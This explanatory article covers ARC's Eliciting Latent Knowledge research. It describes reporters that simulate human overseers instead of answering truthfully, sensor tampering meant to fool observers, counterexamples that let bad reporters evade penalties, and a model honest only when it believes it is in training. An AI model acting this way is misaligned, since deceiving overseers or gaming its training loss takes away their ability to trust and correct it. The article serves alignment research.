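| Reporter | Obvious tampering | Flaw a human could find | Attack humans grasp only with AI help | Attack beyond both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of the observer | Right | Usually wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Best inference in the human net | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
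| Best inference in the AI-extended net | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Direct translator | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Training on labels for the attacks in a column penalizes every reporter that gets those attacks wrong. To separate the direct translator from a reporter that reasons in the AI-extended net, the training data would need labels for attacks that people can't understand even with current AI help, and nobody can supply those. Better AI help would let people understand and label some of these attacks, but a reporter that simulated people with that better help would then get them right too. This would repeat until people understood everything the predictor understands.

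The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concluded that the loss must also depend on how the reporter computes its answers. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its January 2022 contest announcement, ARC wrote, "We suspect you can't solve ELK just by getting better data". It allowed one plausible exception, a loss that is computationally hard to game. The AI would probably have to help compute such a loss, for example by assisting the human or by checking the reporter's answers against one another.

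In the same post, a general strategy for the breaker is to assume that a model trained on some loss chooses whatever outputs make that loss small. The builder then has to explain why training wouldn't produce such a model, or why the builder's own strategy works even if it does. More data changes which outputs make the loss small, but such a model adapts to the new data too.

### Penalties on the reporter

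A regularizer adds a second term to what training minimizes:

total loss = loss on the answers + *λ* × penalty

*λ* sets the weight of the penalty. Since ARC assumes that the labels contain no errors, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss on the answers, and training should favor whichever has the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues consider penalties on complexity, computation time, reliance on variables that the predictor computes late, working with many different predictors, and inconsistency across inputs, and they find a counterexample to each.

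Penalizing complexity looks promising because the human simulator has to contain an entire model of how humans think, while the direct translator only has to map each human concept to its representation in the predictor. But as the predictor's Bayes net grows, translation can become more complex with no obvious limit, while the human model stays the same size.

The human simulator can be detected by its dependence on variables the predictor computes late. It needs the finished video, whereas the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, no human will believe a theft happened, but whether one will happen is still undecided. A reporter that stops at this point and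 answers "not stolen" is faster than an honest one.

The penalty on reporters that work with many predictors relies on the direct translator being specific to one predictor. If the predictor's variables meant something else, the direct translator's answers would be gibberish, while the human simulator would still work with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor, quickly spot-checking whether the predictor matches it, and answering nonsensically if it doesn't. The description is short if the predictor is simple to describe, as a few physical laws that govern a huge number of atoms would be.

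### Computation time and hard questions

The human simulator has to do inference in the human Bayes net to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. A penalty on computation time should therefore favor the translator, but the size of this advantage depends on the training data.

As an invented example, suppose that the human simulator takes a billion steps per question and that the direct translator must look at 1% of the predictor's variables. If the predictor has ten billion variables, the translator takes 100 million steps, a tenth as many as the human simulator. If it has ten trillion, the translator takes 100 billion steps, a hundred times as many as the human simulator.

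Harder questions could reverse this again. If working out the answer in human concepts took ten trillion steps, but the predictor had already worked it out in its own concepts, translation would take a hundredth of the computation that simulation would. A suitable dataset would be full of such questions.

Nobody knows how to build the dataset. Its questions must be ones where direct translation saves more time than any other change to the human simulator, such as a better search method, and they must stay hard enough as predictors grow. For its contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked entrants to assume that a human questioner can't think of questions that force the human simulator into hard inference. ARC did not rule out that the algorithm's designer might find a trick for generating such questions.

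ARC left this open for further research, and Christiano and colleagues thought it much more promising than the strategies they had already rejected. They would accept a reporter that was not fully honest. If the reporter with the lowest regularization penalty used direct translation as one step among others, it would at least contain a translator, and they thought the hardest part of the problem was finding any task for which direct translation is the answer.

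Comparing a reporter's answers across inputs is another possible source of hard questions. This might expose the human simulator, which treats each input separately. Suppose two situations have almost identical actions and videos, but the tampering is obvious in only one of them. A reporter that describes tampering only in the obvious case may be simulating a human.

ARC also gives a subtler example, in which a harmless-looking pattern of memory access, X, makes tampering much more likely. When X is present, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 1% to a successful defense of the diamond. People don't know what X does and put both at 1%. The diamond looks safe in about half of the cases with X. Because people would find the two explanations equally likely, the human simulator assigns 25% to each. It assigns only 0.5% to both happening together, although two unrelated events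 with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator gives 49% for tampering, 1% for a successful defense and about 0.5% for both, as expected if the events are unrelated. A penalty on the strange negative correlation would favor the direct translator.

If training compares answers across randomly chosen sets of inputs, a bad reporter has no way to predict which other answers its own must agree with. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about provers, powerful programs that try to convince a weak checker of some claim. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply to each question. Two provers that can't communicate need answers that stay consistent whatever the checker asks the other, and in general they can't find false answers that do this even in exponential time. With two provers, truthful answers are therefore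 the best strategy for a much wider range of problems.

The counterexample is a reporter that starts from the human simulator's answers, searches for correlations that people would find suspicious, and adjusts its answers to remove them. To adjust them in the right direction, it has to identify where the human model is wrong. Running the full predictor many times would take a lot of computation, but a model twice the size of the human one might be enough to find the errors. If the predictor were a trillion times the size of the human model, running this smaller model would take almost no computation by comparison. ARC calls its argument far from watertight and thinks some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

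### Combining penalties with imitative generalization

A good penalty might produce a reporter that uses direct translation along with various shortcuts. The reporter that stops early in the rigged-camera case is one example. It looks for evidence that the diamond is safe, but also accepts evidence that people will think it is. Most of its answers would be honest, and the shortcut would cause the bad ones.

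If the shortcuts were known in advance, one could search for a translator that scored well when combined with them, then use the translator alone. But the shortcuts depend on the predictor, the human model and the data, so they are generally unknown. Christiano and colleagues suggest finding them with imitative generalization, which would search for the information that most helps a person with AI assistance do well at the training task, penalties included. That information might include both a direct translator and the shortcuts. The same person would then use it to give true answers instead of high-scoring ones.

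ARC thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that researchers could improve the penalties enough for this to work. People would also need the shortcuts in a form they could use, and producing them in that form may take more resources than training a network that uses them without explaining them.

### What ARC would do with little time

ARC's plan for coping with a powerful AI at short notice is to train many reporters and heed a warning from any of them. This also makes it safer to experiment with data, because a dataset that accidentally favors the human simulator spoils only one reporter, and the others can still give a warning. This argument would fail if training rewarded any of the reporters for giving alarming answers.

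Christiano and colleagues recommend collecting labels from different people, who might make different mistakes, and having people check a small set of labels with extreme care. They would train some reporters on cautious data with few errors and others on data made as hard as possible for a bad reporter. People would use debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling as far as these methods allow, especially on deliberately tricky cases. Where possible, some reporters would train on data that the predictor had never seen, so that the predictor couldn't predict with certainty what the human evaluators were capable of.

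Highly skilled labelers would have to invent the tricky cases one at a time, looking for events that someone who knew what happened could easily describe but that would take a lot of computation to reconstruct from the video. ARC thought all this might plausibly work for an ontology mismatch. It would almost certainly fail for a large predictor that has learned to run its own searches or training, because knowledge can then also be in models that the predictor builds as it runs.

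### The 2022 contest

To win a prize, an entry had to survive every counterexample ARC had published. ARC received 197 entries and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No entry received the $50,000 ARC had offered for the most promising new ideas. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but it had already considered most of the general approaches.

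Among the entries that relied on data, the most direct attempt to break the pattern used a series of evaluators. H(1) is a person making a quick judgment, H(2) is the same person with more time or more scientific investigation, and so on, until for some large enough number the judgments are always correct. The proposal was to train a reporter on the first *N* evaluators in the hope that it would learn to give the correct judgments that the series eventually reaches. In *ELK prize results*, ARC replied that the reporter might instead learn H(*M*), a later evaluator who agrees with the data but still misses some kinds of tampering. Labeling each judgment with its evaluator's number would rule out a single H(*M*), because the reporter would also have to reproduce the earlier evaluators' mistakes. But the simplest way to do that is to model the process that produced the data, and such a model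 may behave badly for any number that the process could never have produced.

Other entrants proposed training in simulated worlds, where the programmer knows the truth about every event. ARC thought it would be too hard to build a wide range of realistic enough simulations. A predictor trained only in simulation would probably be worse than one trained on the real world, and if training used both, a reporter that was honest in simulation might not be honest in reality. Machine learning could produce better simulators, but people would then face the original problem of finding out what was happening inside them.

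Hiding random parts of the input was meant to make the human simulator's job harder, because it would have to guess whether the missing parts held a clue. ARC answered that the simulator could choose the best answer given this uncertainty and still be much simpler and faster than the direct translator. Many entrants also suggested AI assistants, but ARC's idea of a human simulator already includes people whose AI helps them train further AI, and so on indefinitely. A simulator of that whole process might be too slow to be learned, or might be right about everything, but entrants would have needed a new argument to show either.

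### From easy cases to hard ones

Another group of entries involved training a series of predictors, each slightly stronger than the last, and penalizing each one's reporter for differing from the previous reporter, so that honesty would carry over from one to the next. Direct translation may well be the easiest way to answer when the predictor is simple enough, and small updates might then preserve it as the predictors get stronger. The Alignment Research Center connects this to a common view among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because honesty needs only small corrections.

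ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it might start by modeling moving objects and later add the rules for single cells, giving the new method little weight at first. As soon as the new method has any weight, a direct translator needs a full new set of translations for cells. If simulating the human is simpler, the reporter may do that whenever the predictor relies on cells and still answer honestly when it relies on objects.

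An early experiment with language models was more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes, which are very simple reporters that read a model's internal activity. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. The researchers knew the right answers and had planted the errors. A simple probe was enough to read most of the answers, but in ARC's worst case, familiar concepts are a very complicated function of the predictor's internal activity.

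### ARC's later research

Of its own ideas, ARC was already most excited in 2021 about one that went beyond the five penalties, which was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. If a diamond is in the room at ten minutes, people expect it to be there at eleven. The direct translator's answers might fit this expectation because the part of the predictor that represents the diamond at ten minutes is strongly connected to the part that represents it at eleven. The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. If researchers could trace such reasons, they might be able to penalize the wrong ones, but ARC admitted that it had no good account of what a "reason" is.

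After the contest, ARC published *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and described the problem in that paper as central to its approach to ELK at the time. The presumption is that quantities are unrelated unless one has found a reason for them to be related. Michael Winer illustrates it with prime factors in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), a personal account of ARC's work. He scores each whole number up to 2³⁰ as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise. To estimate the average score by sampling, one checks *m* numbers and divides their total by *m*, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. ARC's kind of estimate starts from zero, on the presumption that the signs balance and are unrelated, and divides the same total by 2³⁰, so each checked number changes the estimate by only 1/2³⁰.

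ARC now wants to apply this to neural networks. Winer's rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. The baseline strategy makes that assumption when it trains a model on easy cases in the hope that it will be honest on hard ones. ARC would watch a model during training, record the structure that training adds, and use it to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, even if no test had ever shown one. Training would then push this estimate down. Winer accepts ordinary sampling for learning about the world because nothing has optimized the world to fool people, whereas gradient descent has optimized the model to look good to them.

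The results so far are for much simpler systems. *Low probability estimation*, an October 2025 talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, covers earlier work in which methods that use a model's internals outperformed naive sampling, and ARC's later move to small networks with random weights. For one such type of network, Winer reports an algorithm that uses the weights to estimate the average output more efficiently than sampling does. He knows of no non-trivial example where ARC fully understands the structure that training adds.

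The part of the agenda closest to the SmartVault is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. In the vault, for example, the video might show a diamond because there is a picture in front of the lens. According to Winer's post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), nobody has turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now while it studies why models perform well.

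Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes a similar plan in *Returning to ARC*. Researchers would explain how a network achieves its performance in training, use that explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use the predictions to define a better loss. An explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The plan assumes that explaining a network's behavior is not much harder than producing it by gradient descent, which Christiano considers less than 50% likely. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.
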